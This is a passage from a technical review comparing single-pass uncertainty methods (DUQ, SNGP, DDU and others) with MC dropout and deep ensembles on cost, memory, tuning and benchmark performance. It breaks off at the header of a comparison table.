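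The computation saved depends more on the number of passes than on whether they come from dropout or an ensemble. Dropout is often slower because people tend to use more passes with it. Hofman and colleagues, for example, use 100 dropout passes but ten ensemble members.

### When repeated runs are cheap

Monte Carlo dropout can run its passes in parallel. A program can copy an image 100 times into one batch and apply a different dropout pattern to each copy. If the GPU would otherwise be partly idle, the user waits little longer than for a single pass. Ensemble members can also run in parallel on separate GPUs. Parallel processing doesn't help on a phone, which has little spare capacity, or on a busy server, where the 100 copies take the place of 99 images from other users.

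Parallel hardware shortens the wait but doesn't reduce energy use, which depends mainly on the total arithmetic and how much data the chip moves. Published energy measurements for these methods are scarce, but Hofman and colleagues' CIFAR-10 settings allow a rough estimate of the computation. They train on 45,000 images for 200 epochs. If training on an image once counts as three forward passes, one network takes the equivalent of 27 million forward passes to train, and the nine extra members of a ten-member ensemble take 243 million.

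At test time, the ensemble needs nine more passes per image than a single network, so the saving on predictions matches the saving on training after 27 million images. With fewer images, most of the energy that a single-pass method saves comes from training. Dropout saves the same amount in training, but with 100 passes it uses 90 more per image than the ensemble, so after about 2.7 million images it has used more energy in total than the ensemble.

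Monte Carlo dropout takes much less computation when only the last layers use it. Everything before the first dropout layer gives the same result on every run, so that part only has to run once. In Gal and Ghahramani's rotated-digit experiment, where dropout came just before the last layer, 100 runs required only one pass through most of the network. In a ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes, the last layer takes about 2 million multiplications and the whole network about 4.1 billion, so repeating the last layer 100 times adds about 5 per cent. But all the runs then share the same features, so the variation between them doesn't capture uncertainty about the earlier layers.

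### Matrices that grow with the number of classes

The matrices that single-pass methods add are small compared with the network when there are ten classes, but not when there are 1,000. The next table gives the memory each method needs beyond that of one network, at 4 bytes per number. DUQ has n = 512, as in Hofman and colleagues' benchmark, and SNGP has D = 1,024.

| Method | ResNet-18, 10 classes | ResNet-50, 1,000 classes |
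|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five (four more networks) | 179 MB | 0.41 GB |
| Dropout | 0 | 0 |
| DUQ | 10.5 MB | 4.2 GB |
| SNGP, one covariance matrix per class | 42 MB | 4.2 GB |
| DDU, one covariance matrix per class | 10.5 MB | 16.8 GB |
| DDU, one shared covariance matrix | 1 MB | 16.8 MB |

A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so each DDU covariance matrix has 2,048² (about 4.2 million) entries and takes 16.8 MB. A thousand of these matrices take 16.8 GB, while an ensemble of five ResNet-50s takes about 0.5 GB. The matrices are symmetric, so storing only half of each reduces the total to 8.4 GB, which is still about 16 times the size of the ensemble.

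The growth in memory is already noticeable on datasets smaller than ImageNet. For a Wide ResNet with 640 features and 100 classes, DDU's matrices take 164 MB, compared with about 146 MB for the network's weights.

The matrices also take time to use. To score one image, DDU multiplies the feature vector by every class's matrix, which takes about 4.2 billion multiplications on ImageNet, as many as the network's own pass. Storing the matrices in triangular form halves that number. The GPU also has to read the matrices from memory, and at 2,000 GB a second, reading 16.8 GB takes about 8 milliseconds, longer than the ordinary Wide ResNet took per image in the table of timings. A large batch spreads that delay over many images, but a system that handles one image at a time incurs the full delay for each.

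Mukhoti and colleagues nevertheless fitted one matrix per class on ImageNet, where a shared matrix detected OOD inputs less well. Hofman and colleagues also describe fitting DDU class by class, but they don't say how they stored the matrices. Memory need not have prevented either group from doing this, since the smallest GPU that Hofman and colleagues list, the A100, has at least 40 GB, but it would be a problem on a phone or a camera.

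ImageNet also has too few images to fit a separate covariance matrix for each class. With 2,048 features, each class needs at least 2,049 images, but ImageNet has only about 1,281 per class, so the matrices can't be inverted without modification. DDU has the same problem when labels are scarce. A single matrix shared by all classes avoids this because it is fitted to all 1.28 million images. Scoring then takes very little computation, since the program can transform an image's features once and measure ordinary distances to the 1,000 class means.

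SNGP needs a separate matrix for each class because the factor p(1 − p), which weights each training example, differs between classes. Using one common weight would leave a single matrix of 4.2 MB, but the variance would be cruder. SNGP's developers wrote in 2022 that it scales easily to ImageNet, and called Gaussian mixtures on regularised features computationally prohibitive at that scale. Mukhoti and colleagues' results show that "prohibitive" is too strong for a research GPU.

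For DUQ, the 4.2 GB consists of class matrices that gradient descent trains, so training also needs memory for their gradients and usually for further copies that the optimiser keeps. Hofman and colleagues report DUQ results for CIFAR-10 but not for ImageNet.

### Cheaper ways to get several predictions

The comparison so far has been with full ensembles and full dropout runs, but several methods repeat less of the network than a full ensemble does. Gillis and Trappenberg sort uncertainty methods by how they produce predictions and by how much of the network they repeat, and methods that repeat more of it generally need more computation.

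BatchEnsemble stores one weight matrix W for each layer and gives each member m two short vectors, r_m and s_m. The member's weights are

W_m = W ∘ (r_m s_mᵀ)

where ∘ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. In a layer with 2,048 inputs and 1,000 outputs, W has about 2 million weights, and each member adds only 3,048 numbers. Ten members therefore increase the storage by 1.5 per cent.

The program never has to build W_m, because the output for an input x is

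W_m x = r_m ∘ W(s_m ∘ x)

BatchEnsemble scales the inputs, multiplies them by a shared matrix W and scales the outputs. Each member m still needs its own multiplication by W, because the scaled input s_m ∘ x differs between members. BatchEnsemble therefore saves memory but does nearly as much arithmetic as a full ensemble at test time. Its advantage over separate networks is that the members fit into one batch on one GPU.

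Packed-Ensembles, which Olivier Laurent and colleagues published in 2023, also reduce the arithmetic. They split the channels of one network into groups that exchange no information until the end, so each group acts as a small separate network. Splitting a layer into four groups divides its weights by four, because each output connects to only a quarter of the inputs. Doubling the layer's width then multiplies the weights by four, giving an ensemble of four with about as many weights as the original network. Each member has half the original width, however, and may be less accurate on its own.

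A shared-backbone ensemble trains one set of feature layers and several last layers, or heads. Hofman and colleagues' version has ten linear heads, and on ImageNet the nine extra heads add about 74 MB and increase the arithmetic by less than half a per cent. As with dropout in the last layer, all the members use the same features. Other versions also repeat some of the later feature layers, which restores some of the variety of a full ensemble but also some of its computation.

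The last-layer Laplace approximation needs no extra ensemble members or special architecture. It keeps a trained classifier's features fixed and fits a Gaussian around the last layer's weights, as SNGP does for the weights on its cosine features. It runs the network once at test time, so SNGP and DDU save no passes compared with it.

The method's memory use depends on how accurately it describes the Gaussian distribution over the weights. The last layer of a ResNet-50 has 20,480 weights for ten classes, and their full covariance matrix takes 1.7 GB. It would take 168 GB with 100 classes and 16.8 TB with 1,000. The usual solution is a Kronecker factorisation, which approximates this matrix as the Kronecker product of two smaller ones, one for the features and one for the classes. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the two take about 21 MB together.

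Peak memory can be large even when the factors are small. Wilson and colleagues used the Kronecker version on ResNet-50s and measured a peak of 11.7 GB on CIFAR-10 but 38.6 GB on CIFAR-100. A likely cause is that the software computes how every class score depends on every last-layer weight. For one image with 100 classes, that is 100 × 204,800 numbers, or 82 MB, which is a hundred times as much as with ten classes. Wilson and colleagues did not include this method or ensembles in their ImageNet experiments.

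They propose sampling the last layer instead. Their program makes several copies of the trained last-layer weights, shifts each copy at random, and then trains it until it again gives the original network's outputs on the training data. The copies end up agreeing where the data determine the answer and differing elsewhere. This is much cheaper than doing the same for all the weights of the network:

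| Model and data | Last layer only | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 34 seconds, 10.5 GB | 7.6 minutes, 22 GB |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 10.7 hours, 14.8 GB | 22 hours, 66 GB |
| GPT-2 (a language model), film reviews | 16 minutes, 21 GB | 2.6 hours, 71 GB |

Wilson and colleagues found the uncertainty estimates about equally good. On CIFAR-10, the 34 seconds are negligible compared with the nearly five hours that each ResNet-50 in their ensemble took to train. But on ImageNet, sampling the last layer took 10.7 hours, while dropout with ten passes took 1.4. Sampling only the last layer can still be slow if it requires many passes over 1.28 million images. Saving the features of all the training images would take about 10.5 GB and avoid rerunning the rest of the network.

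Variational Bayesian last layers learn a distribution over the last layer's weights together with the rest of the network, instead of fitting it after training. Each class has a mean weight vector and a covariance. One pass then gives a normal distribution for every class score. Hofman and colleagues draw 100 sets of scores from these distributions, which takes very little time because the network doesn't run again.

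The covariances bring back the memory problem. With 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, full covariances take 8.4 GB even in triangular form, and training needs several times that for gradients and the optimiser's copies. Hofman and colleagues used full covariances on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet they used only the diagonals, which take 8.2 MB. A diagonal records how uncertain each weight is, but not how the uncertainties of different weights are related.

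## What do single-pass methods demand of the architecture and the tuning?

MC dropout requires choosing a dropout rate, the layers to apply it to and the number of passes. If the rate is too high, the network loses accuracy, and if it is too low, the passes vary too little to indicate uncertainty. A deep ensemble requires choosing only the number of members. Single-pass methods avoid repeated runs by changing the network itself, and each change adds settings to choose. Mukhoti and colleagues make this criticism of DUQ and SNGP, whose special output layers change training substantially.

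The table lists the changes, with Hofman and colleagues' values in brackets. They generally took these values from the paper that introduced each method. DDU's spectral limit comes from Mukhoti and colleagues' digit experiments.

| Method | Change to the network | Change to the loss or training | Settings to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Dropout layers, if it has none | None | Rate (0.5), placement, passes (100) |
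| Ensemble | None | Several training runs | Members (10) |
| DUQ | Class centroids replace the softmax layer | Yes-or-no loss per class, gradient penalty, moving-average centroids | Centroid size (512), length scale (0.1), moving-average decay (0.999), penalty weight (0.5) |
| SNGP | Residual blocks with spectral normalisation; random cosines before the output | Covariance matrices computed at the end | Random features (1,024), spectral limit (6.0), ridge penalty (1.0), width of the random weights (1.0 or 0.05) |
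| DUE | Residual blocks with spectral normalisation; Gaussian process output | ELBO replaces cross-entropy | Spectral limit, number of inducing points, kernel |
| DDU | Residual blocks with spectral normalisation; leaky ReLU and averaging shortcuts | Gaussians fitted after training | Spectral limit (3) |

DDU has the fewest settings to tune of the single-pass methods, and Valdenegro-Toro considers it much easier to implement than DUQ. *Improving Deep Learning Model Calibration for Cardiac Applications using Deterministic Uncertainty Networks* (2024) lists two settings for DDU, the spectral limit and the momentum of gradient descent. Momentum is a setting for any network trained with it, so only the spectral limit is specific to DDU.

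### DUQ's four settings

The length scale in DUQ sets how far an input may lie from a centroid before it is classed as unfamiliar. If a test image's features typically differ from the centroid by 0.2 per coordinate, the kernel value is 0.0003 with a length scale of 0.05, 0.14 with 0.1 and 0.92 with 0.5. Too short a scale flags ordinary images, and too long a scale fails to flag unfamiliar ones.

The network can partly compensate for the choice of length scale. Doubling the length scale and all the class matrices leaves every kernel value unchanged, because the centroids scale with the matrices. The length scale therefore matters mainly through its interaction with the starting weights, the learning rate and the penalty on large weights. If the features start at a typical difference of 1 from the correct centroid, that class alone adds 50 to the loss with a length scale of 0.1 and 200 with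 0.05. A ten-class softmax network starts with a loss of about 2.3, so these much larger losses produce very large first updates.

A moving-average decay of 0.999 averages the centroids over roughly the last 1,000 batches, which is nearly three passes through the data in Hofman and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs. With a decay of 0.9, the average would cover about ten batches and the centroids would fluctuate. With 0.9999, it would cover 28 passes and the centroids would lag behind the current features. The number of classes also matters, because a batch of 128 images contains about 13 per class on CIFAR-10 but only one or two on CIFAR-100.

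The centroid size needs less careful tuning. The kernel averages the squared differences over the coordinates, so changing the size doesn't require a new length scale. A very small centroid loses information that might have distinguished unfamiliar inputs, and a large one uses more memory per class.

The penalty weight trades accuracy against sensitivity. Too little weight lets the features collapse, while too much makes the network respond to changes that are irrelevant to the label. The penalty also grows much faster when the gradient is too large than when it is too small. With a weight of 0.5, a network with zero gradient incurs a penalty of 0.5, but one whose gradient has length 3 incurs 0.5 × (9 − 1)², or 32, which can outweigh the classification loss. Mukhoti and colleagues prefer spectral normalisation partly because it makes training more stable.

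### SNGP's settings

SNGP approximates the kernel badly when it has too few random features. Cutting the number of features from 1,024 to 128 raises the typical error from about 0.03 to 0.09.

The ridge penalty is the multiple of the identity matrix that SNGP adds to the inverse covariance, and it fixes the variance far from the data at one divided by the penalty. Return to the example of 100 training examples that share a cosine vector and add 9 to the inverse variance:

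| Ridge penalty | Variance at the training examples | Variance at a close neighbour (kernel value 0.99) | Variance far away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.11 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.01 |

A penalty of 100 gives familiar and unfamiliar inputs nearly the same variance, while a penalty of 0.001 makes even an input right next to the training data look highly uncertain.

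Researchers usually choose a spectral limit no looser than 6.0. A tighter limit reduces accuracy, while a looser one rarely takes effect. Valdenegro-Toro describes a stricter version that divides every weight matrix by its spectral norm so that no layer can stretch distances. The choice of limit affects whether the theory applies, since the low-frequency property that Smith and colleagues tested sometimes failed at a limit of 6.

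The standard deviation of SNGP's random weights gets less attention than the other settings but may matter more. A standard deviation of s gives the kernel a length scale of 1/s. Hofman and colleagues use 1.0 on CIFAR-10 but 0.05 on ImageNet, where a ResNet-50 has 2,048 features. With 0.05, two pictures of the same dog that differ by 0.3 in each of those features have a kernel value of 0.79. With 1.0, the value is about 10⁻⁴⁰, and SNGP would treat the pictures as unrelated.

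*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* found no difference between drawing 10 and 10,000 sets of class scores from SNGP, so that setting hardly matters. The benchmark still searched over whether to normalise the batch-normalisation layers and whether to add layer normalisation before the Gaussian process.

### Tuning for inputs nobody has seen

Accuracy on held-out familiar images is enough to tune an ordinary classifier, but it doesn't measure whether a penalty weight or spectral limit keeps unfamiliar inputs apart from familiar ones. Tuning on a sample of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs addresses this, but only for inputs like those in the sample.

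*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* trained its version of Lee's Mahalanobis method to combine scores from several layers, using ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur and similar damage at the second of five strengths. The method was the best of 18 at detecting damage of that strength, but it had no advantage at the third.

Searching for good settings also uses up the computation that a single pass is meant to save. Trying every combination of three values for each of DUQ's four settings takes 81 training runs, each about four times as long as an ordinary one, while an ensemble of ten networks takes ten ordinary runs. The search only has to be done once if the settings carry over to new data, but some of the worst results for these methods come from settings that did not.

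### Where training fails

Mukhoti and colleagues left DUQ out of their CIFAR-100 comparison because its loss did not converge. The form of the loss probably contributes. For every image, one term pulls the features towards the correct centroid and 99 push them away from the others. Until the network can tell classes apart, the loss is lowest when every kernel value is one divided by the number of classes, so 0.1 for ten classes and 0.01 for 100. At 0.01, the features sit about three length scales from every centroid, even the correct one. A hundred classes need not prevent training, however, since Liu and colleagues included DUQ networks with 100 and 150 classes in their 2020 comparison. The outcome also seems to depend on the implementation and settings.

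On ImageNet, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* dropped DUQ because of memory and stability problems. The memory problem comes from DUQ's 4.2 GB of class matrices.

The most striking failures come from Hofman and colleagues' active-learning test on OpenML 6, a table of 20,000 capital letters, each described by a handful of measurements. The base network was plain, with two hidden layers of 1,024 units. Each of the ten runs started with 1,000 labelled letters and added 1,000 more in each of ten rounds. The score is test accuracy averaged over the course of each run and across the ten runs.

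| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain network, random choice of letters | 0.934 |
| DDU | 0.943 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.960 |
| MC dropout | 0.962 |
| SNGP | 0.286 |
| DUQ | 0.202 |

The DUQ and SNGP networks hardly learned to classify. Their scores are too low to be explained by a poor choice of letters, because choosing letters at random gives 0.934. Guessing among 26 letters would give 0.04.

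DDU also uses spectral normalisation, but it keeps the softmax layer and the cross-entropy loss, and it learned normally. This suggests that the output layers caused the other two methods to fail. For SNGP, the width of the random weights is a plausible cause. If two letters differ by 0.3 in each of the 1,024 features, a width of 1.0 gives a kernel value of about 10⁻²⁰, so nothing learned from one letter helps with the next. Better settings might make both methods work, but dropout and ensembles worked here with the same dropout rate and number of members as everywhere else.

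The failure doesn't occur on all data. On CIFAR-10, DUQ scored 0.824, above random choice (0.794) but below the ensemble (0.843), while SNGP scored 0.739. On a second table, with five classes, DUQ (0.803) and SNGP (0.649) again scored below random choice (0.875), but so did the ensemble (0.783) and dropout (0.655) when they chose by epistemic uncertainty.

### Do the constraints earn their place?

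Mukhoti and colleagues tested how much DDU depends on architecture by training three networks on ImageNet and using each to detect ImageNet-O, a set of images from other classes chosen because they fool classifiers. VGG-16 has neither skip connections nor spectral normalisation. The AUROC values are close to 0.5 because the test is hard.

| Network | Accuracy | AUROC, DDU | AUROC, mutual information of three networks |
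|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 72.5% | 0.517 | 0.566 |
| ResNet-50 | 74.8% | 0.594 | 0.555 |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 76.8% | 0.632 | 0.580 |

DDU's score depends heavily on the architecture and is barely better than chance on VGG-16, whereas the ensemble's score varies by only 0.025 across architectures. DDU therefore needs a suitable architecture in a way that an ensemble doesn't, but it isn't limited to ResNets. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it also beat the other single-pass methods on DenseNet-121, which appends earlier features to later ones instead of adding them.

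Mukhoti and colleagues interpret the VGG-16 result as support for the bi-Lipschitz constraint. But as in their digit test, VGG-16 lacks both parts of the recipe, and they acknowledge that skip connections may contribute on their own.

Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023), in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, compared networks with no constraint, with residual connections alone, and with the full bi-Lipschitz constraint. They used DUE and NatPN, a successor to PostNet that fits a normalising flow to the features. They attribute most of the protection against feature collapse to the residual connections. The full constraint improved OOD detection on the easier MNIST and CIFAR-10, but not significantly on CIFAR-100 or on Camelyon, a set of tissue images. Requiring the network to reconstruct its input did not prevent collapse, even on toy problems.

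Charpentier and colleagues also found a drawback to the constraint when they trained networks on grey digits and tested them on coloured ones. The constrained network has to represent colour, which helps it detect that a red 7 is unusual, but it classifies red 7s less accurately. An unconstrained network can ignore colour and classify the 7 correctly. Which behaviour is better depends on whether the user wants unusual inputs flagged or classified.

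Smith and colleagues and Postels and colleagues also found no reliable gain from tighter constraints. Most of the benefit seems to come from residual connections, which ResNets already have. The evidence for spectral normalisation comes mainly from small, clean datasets.

Ordinary training also shapes the features in ways the constraints don't address. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reviews work on neural collapse, the tendency of a well-trained classifier to squeeze each class's features towards a single point. With ten classes, the class means then span only nine directions, however many features the network has. This could help or hurt a single-pass score. Tight clusters leave more empty space where unfamiliar inputs can fall, but a network that responds to only nine directions may place those inputs inside a cluster.

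According to *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Haas and colleagues found that features close to neural collapse make OOD inputs harder to separate, and that L2 normalisation partly offsets this. L2 normalisation divides each feature vector by its length, so that (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). It changes the network less than spectral normalisation does, because it only adds one step before the output layer.

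### Training choices that matter more

Gawlikowski and colleagues warned in 2021 that a single network gives only one prediction, which can be very sensitive to the architecture, the training procedure and the data. Charpentier and colleagues' experiments support this, and most of the sensitivity is to factors other than the constraints.

Both DUE and NatPN improved when the feature layers and the output layer had different learning rates. The best ratio depends on the data. For DUE, the output layer's best learning rate was a tenth of the feature layers' rate on MNIST but 500 times that rate on tissue images. Training both parts together worked better than freezing the feature layers and training only the output layer.

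The density model mattered even more for NatPN. On CIFAR-100, a simple normalising flow detected OOD inputs with an AUROC of 0.51, and a more flexible one reached 0.73. In Hofman and colleagues' benchmark, NatPN scored between 0.22 and 0.26 on CIFAR-10, far below guessing, so it usually rated OOD images as more familiar than in-distribution ones. Adding features generally helped both methods, but too many made training numerically unstable and OOD detection worse.

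The choice of prior made little difference to DUE, whose AUROC on CIFAR-100 stayed between 0.757 and 0.762 across five kernels. This is an advantage over Bayesian neural networks, which can be very sensitive to their prior.

Charpentier and colleagues' training recipe also has more than one stage. On CIFAR, they first trained the features for 200 epochs with the ordinary loss, then trained the features and output layer together for 20. NatPN needed another 5 warm-up epochs before the joint stage and 200 epochs of training for its output layer after it.

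### Pretrained networks and transformers

The choice of pretraining data had the largest effect. The table gives Charpentier and colleagues' results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, with AUROC averaged over five OOD datasets.

| Pretraining | DUE accuracy | DUE AUROC | NatPN accuracy | NatPN AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 0.800 | 78.5% | 0.858 |
| A tenth of CIFAR-100 | 63.9% | 0.724 | 67.3% | 0.785 |
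| All of CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 0.817 | 76.3% | 0.769 |
| ImageNet | 82.4% | 0.902 | 84.2% | 0.891 |

ImageNet pretraining raised DUE's AUROC by 0.10, but the bi-Lipschitz constraint brought no significant gain on the same dataset. Part of the improvement may reflect an easier test, because one of the five OOD datasets, STL-10, consists of photographs taken from ImageNet, and the pretrained network had already been trained on similar images.

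Applying a single-pass method to an already trained network is less straightforward, because spectral normalisation changes the trained weights and the network needs further training to recover. Hofman and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet and measured selective prediction by the area under the accuracy curve. The plain network scored 0.927, and DDU, which keeps the softmax layer, scored 0.928. As with the letters, performance fell with the method that replaces that layer, SNGP, which scored 0.892.

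A network can keep its accuracy and still give a poor density score. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, which also started from pretrained ResNet-50s, DDU was the worst of 18 methods at telling mildly damaged ImageNet photographs from clean ones, with an AUROC of 0.675. This may be because ImageNet has too few images per class to fit DDU's covariance matrices properly, rather than because of the pretraining.

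Transformers process an input as a set of vectors, called tokens, and let each token draw on the others through attention. Their blocks already have skip connections, which are half of the recipe. Charpentier and colleagues put DUE and NatPN on Swin, a vision transformer with about as many weights as a ResNet-50. DUE's accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 82.4 to 86.9 per cent, and its AUROC stayed level, at 0.899 against 0.902. NatPN's AUROC was 0.902 against 0.891, but the difference was within the spread between runs. Distance and density scores therefore work on a transformer's features, at least after pretraining. Charpentier and colleagues tested the bi-Lipschitz constraint only on residual networks, so the Swin results don't show whether spectral normalisation helps transformers.

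The proof behind the spectral constraint does not carry over to attention, because limiting the weight matrices does not limit how far attention can stretch its input. For example, if three tokens are the single numbers q, 10 and −10, and every weight matrix is 1, attention replaces q with an average of all three, weighted by amounts that depend on q. Moving q from 0 to 0.01 moves the average from 0 to 0.67, so the layer stretches the change 67 times, although no weight matrix stretches its input. Transformers usually rescale their tokens before attention, which keeps them from growing so large. The stretch in a trained transformer may therefore be modest, but the spectral constraint does not guarantee this, so anyone relying on it has to measure the stretch.

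## How well do single-pass methods perform against dropout and ensembles?

How well single-pass methods perform depends on the size of the problem and on what the uncertainty score is used for. In 2021, the single-pass method DDU matched an ensemble of five networks at detecting when small photographs were unfamiliar. A 2022 study found that most single-pass scores were poor at predicting which answers were wrong. A benchmark from November 2026 found that DDU lost its advantage on ImageNet.

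### The results of 2021

Mukhoti and colleagues trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and measured how well each score separated CIFAR-10 test images from images in three datasets the networks had not been trained on: SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-100, and Tiny ImageNet (shrunken ImageNet pictures). The table gives the AUROC averaged over 25 runs.

| Method | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
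|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, softmax entropy | 96.0% | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| DUQ | 94.6% | 0.937 | 0.859 | 0.868 |
| SNGP | 96.0% | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
| DDU, feature density | 96.0% | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| Ensemble of five, predictive entropy | 96.6% | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |
| Ensemble of five, mutual information | 96.6% | 0.972 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

DDU and the ensemble performed about equally well. On house numbers, the gap between their scores, 0.979 and 0.977, was smaller than the spread between runs. DDU was the only single-pass method that beat the plain network on all three collections. The plain network did better than DUQ on all three and better than SNGP on house numbers.

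The ensemble still classified more accurately, scoring 96.6 per cent on CIFAR-10 against 96.0 for DDU, and 82.8 per cent on CIFAR-100 against 81.0. With the networks trained on CIFAR-100, the ensemble and DDU were again level at recognising Tiny ImageNet pictures (0.830 and 0.831), while SNGP (0.789) did worse than the plain network (0.815). The ensemble was also slightly better calibrated after temperature scaling, with an expected calibration error on CIFAR-10 of 0.76 per cent, against 0.85 for DDU, 1.55 for DUQ and 1.8 for SNGP.

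DDU beat an ensemble of three ResNet-50s on ImageNet-O, where the plain network's softmax entropy scored 0.507, no better than guessing. DDU's win is weak evidence of how it would perform on ordinary images, because ImageNet-O's images were chosen to fool classifiers, which puts scores based on class probabilities at a disadvantage.

### Can the scores predict mistakes?

These tests measure whether a score can separate two collections of images. Someone using a classifier usually also needs to know whether a particular answer is wrong. Postels and colleagues tested this by comparing six single-pass methods with softmax entropy, MC dropout and ensembles of ten networks. They used the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 test images with 15 kinds of damage, such as noise and motion blur, each at five increasing strengths.

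They could not measure calibration in the usual sense, because most single-pass methods give no probability to compare with the accuracy. They measured a weaker property instead, which is whether wrong predictions get higher uncertainty than right ones. Their first measure is an AUROC, here the chance that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. The second is the relative area under the lift curve. It sorts the N predictions from most to least certain and computes

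AULC = (1/N) · Σ_i F_i / F_R − 1

where F_i is the accuracy of the i most certain predictions and F_R is the accuracy of a random selection. Dividing the result by the value for a perfect ordering gives the relative area, which is 1 for a perfect ordering, 0 for a random one and negative for one that is worse than random.

Suppose a network makes four predictions that are right, wrong, right and wrong, ordered from most to least certain. The accuracies F_i are 1, 0.5, 0.67 and 0.5, and F_R is 0.5, so the AULC is 0.33. The perfect order (right, right, wrong, wrong) gives 0.58, so the relative area is 0.57. The AUROC is 0.75, because the wrong prediction is the less certain one in three of the four right-wrong pairs.

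| Method | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-10, relative area | CIFAR-100, AUROC | CIFAR-100, relative area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.708 | 0.762 | 0.596 |
| MC dropout | 0.866 | 0.829 | 0.818 | 0.726 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.850 | 0.833 | 0.824 | 0.713 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.766 | 0.788 | 0.623 |
| DUQ | 0.773 | 0.614 | did not converge | did not converge |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.441 | 0.635 | 0.339 |
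| MIR | 0.790 | 0.697 | 0.726 | 0.514 |
| DCU | 0.794 | 0.706 | 0.750 | 0.558 |
| PostNet | 0.784 | 0.676 | 0.743 | 0.603 |

Dropout and ensembles did best. SNGP was the only single-pass method to beat softmax entropy on every measure, and the only one of the six whose score comes from a full predictive distribution. The methods that score the density of the features did worse, and DDU came last.

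Mukhoti and colleagues used the same damaged CIFAR-10 images in 2021 and found DDU ahead of the other single-pass methods. They measured whether the score separated damaged images from clean ones, so the two results can both be true. A slightly blurred photograph of a cat has unusual features, so DDU gives it a lower density, but the network may still classify it correctly. In that case the lower density is useful for detecting damage but misleading for predicting mistakes.

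DDU leaves ambiguous images to softmax entropy, so its density is not meant to catch every mistake. That may not fully explain the mistakes it misses, because Postels and colleagues found that the mutual information of dropout and ensembles, which measures only epistemic uncertainty, predicted mistakes better than softmax entropy did. This fits their argument that a density from one fixed set of weights leaves out part of the uncertainty.

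A method can be excellent at detecting unfamiliar images but mediocre at predicting errors. After contrastive pretraining, DCU detected house numbers as unfamiliar with an AUROC of 0.992 and CIFAR-100 images with 0.921, compared with 0.937 and 0.758 for the ensemble. But it scored 0.794 at predicting mistakes on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, far below the ensemble's 0.850. MIR shows a similar pattern, with 0.916 on house numbers and 0.790 on mistakes. DDU's results are weak evidence for this, because Postels and colleagues' version of DDU also did badly at OOD detection.

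### Segmentation and changing weather

Postels and colleagues then moved to semantic segmentation, where each pixel is a separate prediction. They tested only three single-pass methods on this task because DUQ did not converge, DCU's contrastive training needed too much computation, and PostNet's training was unstable. For DDU and MIR, they computed an uncertainty score at each location of the network's coarse feature map and interpolated the scores to pixels.

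The tests used two sets of street scenes. The first was Cityscapes, a set of photographs, with the same 15 kinds of damage. The second came from CARLA, a driving simulator, where conditions could be changed gradually. The CARLA training data came from four towns at midday. The test scenes lowered the sun in steps from overhead to five degrees below the horizon, and added rain in four steps.

| Method | Cityscapes, AUROC | Cityscapes, relative area | CARLA, AUROC | CARLA, relative area |
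|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, softmax entropy | 0.815 | 0.737 | 0.854 | 0.818 |
| MC dropout | 0.846 | 0.785 | 0.843 | 0.730 |
| Ensemble | 0.835 | 0.751 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.759 | 0.853 | 0.813 |
| DDU | 0.731 | 0.542 | 0.467 | −0.038 |
| MIR | 0.729 | 0.564 | 0.744 | 0.619 |

DDU scored worse than random guessing on CARLA. A likely reason is that fading light changes the features of the whole scene, so the density falls for pixels the network still labels correctly as well as for those it mislabels.

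Segmentation accuracy hardly changed. On clean Cityscapes images, the mean intersection over union, which measures how well predicted and true regions overlap, was 0.505 for DDU and 0.503 for the plain network. Postels and colleagues therefore conclude that single-pass methods can handle realistic tasks, and that their weakness is in their uncertainty estimates.

They also write that SNGP consistently beat softmax entropy. Their figures support this on Cityscapes, but on CARLA SNGP was marginally behind on both measures. Dropout was behind too, and the ensemble led only on AUROC. In the most realistic of their tests, the ten-network ensemble hardly improved on a single plain network. However, all the networks tended to label the sky as "building" in the darkest scenes, and the plain network was the most confident in this error.

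Large changes in conditions are hard for ensembles too. *Mitigating Distributional Shift in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation from Unlabelled Data* (2024) tests Cityscapes-trained networks on drives through London, the New Forest and Scotland, where segmentation accuracy was 0.571, 0.538 and 0.394. An ensemble of ten was about 13 per cent better at predicting its own mistakes in the New Forest than in London, but between 16 and 26 per cent worse in Scotland than in the New Forest. Methods that score a network's internal representations were less robust to both changes than the ensemble and related methods, and the difference was largest in Scotland.

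Ensembles do not reliably produce calibrated probabilities under such changes either. In *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026), averaging several networks improved the segmentation of damaged Cityscapes images, but whether it reduced the calibration error depended on the averaging method and the error measure. Recalibrating the averaged probabilities helped most when it did not change the predicted classes. On badly damaged images, a recalibration method that could change them altered 11.1 per cent of the predictions and lowered the overlap score to 57.7, compared with 68.2 for a method that could not change them.

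### One test, four studies

Several studies have run DDU's best-known test, CIFAR-10 against house numbers. The latest, *Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation* (Sarhangzadeh, Shebly and Oner, 2026), proposes a rival method that runs one network five times while randomly switching its activation functions, and compares it with DDU, dropout and ensembles. The table gives the AUROC from each study, which for ensembles is based on mutual information where the study reports it.

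| Study | DDU | SNGP | MC dropout | Ensemble |
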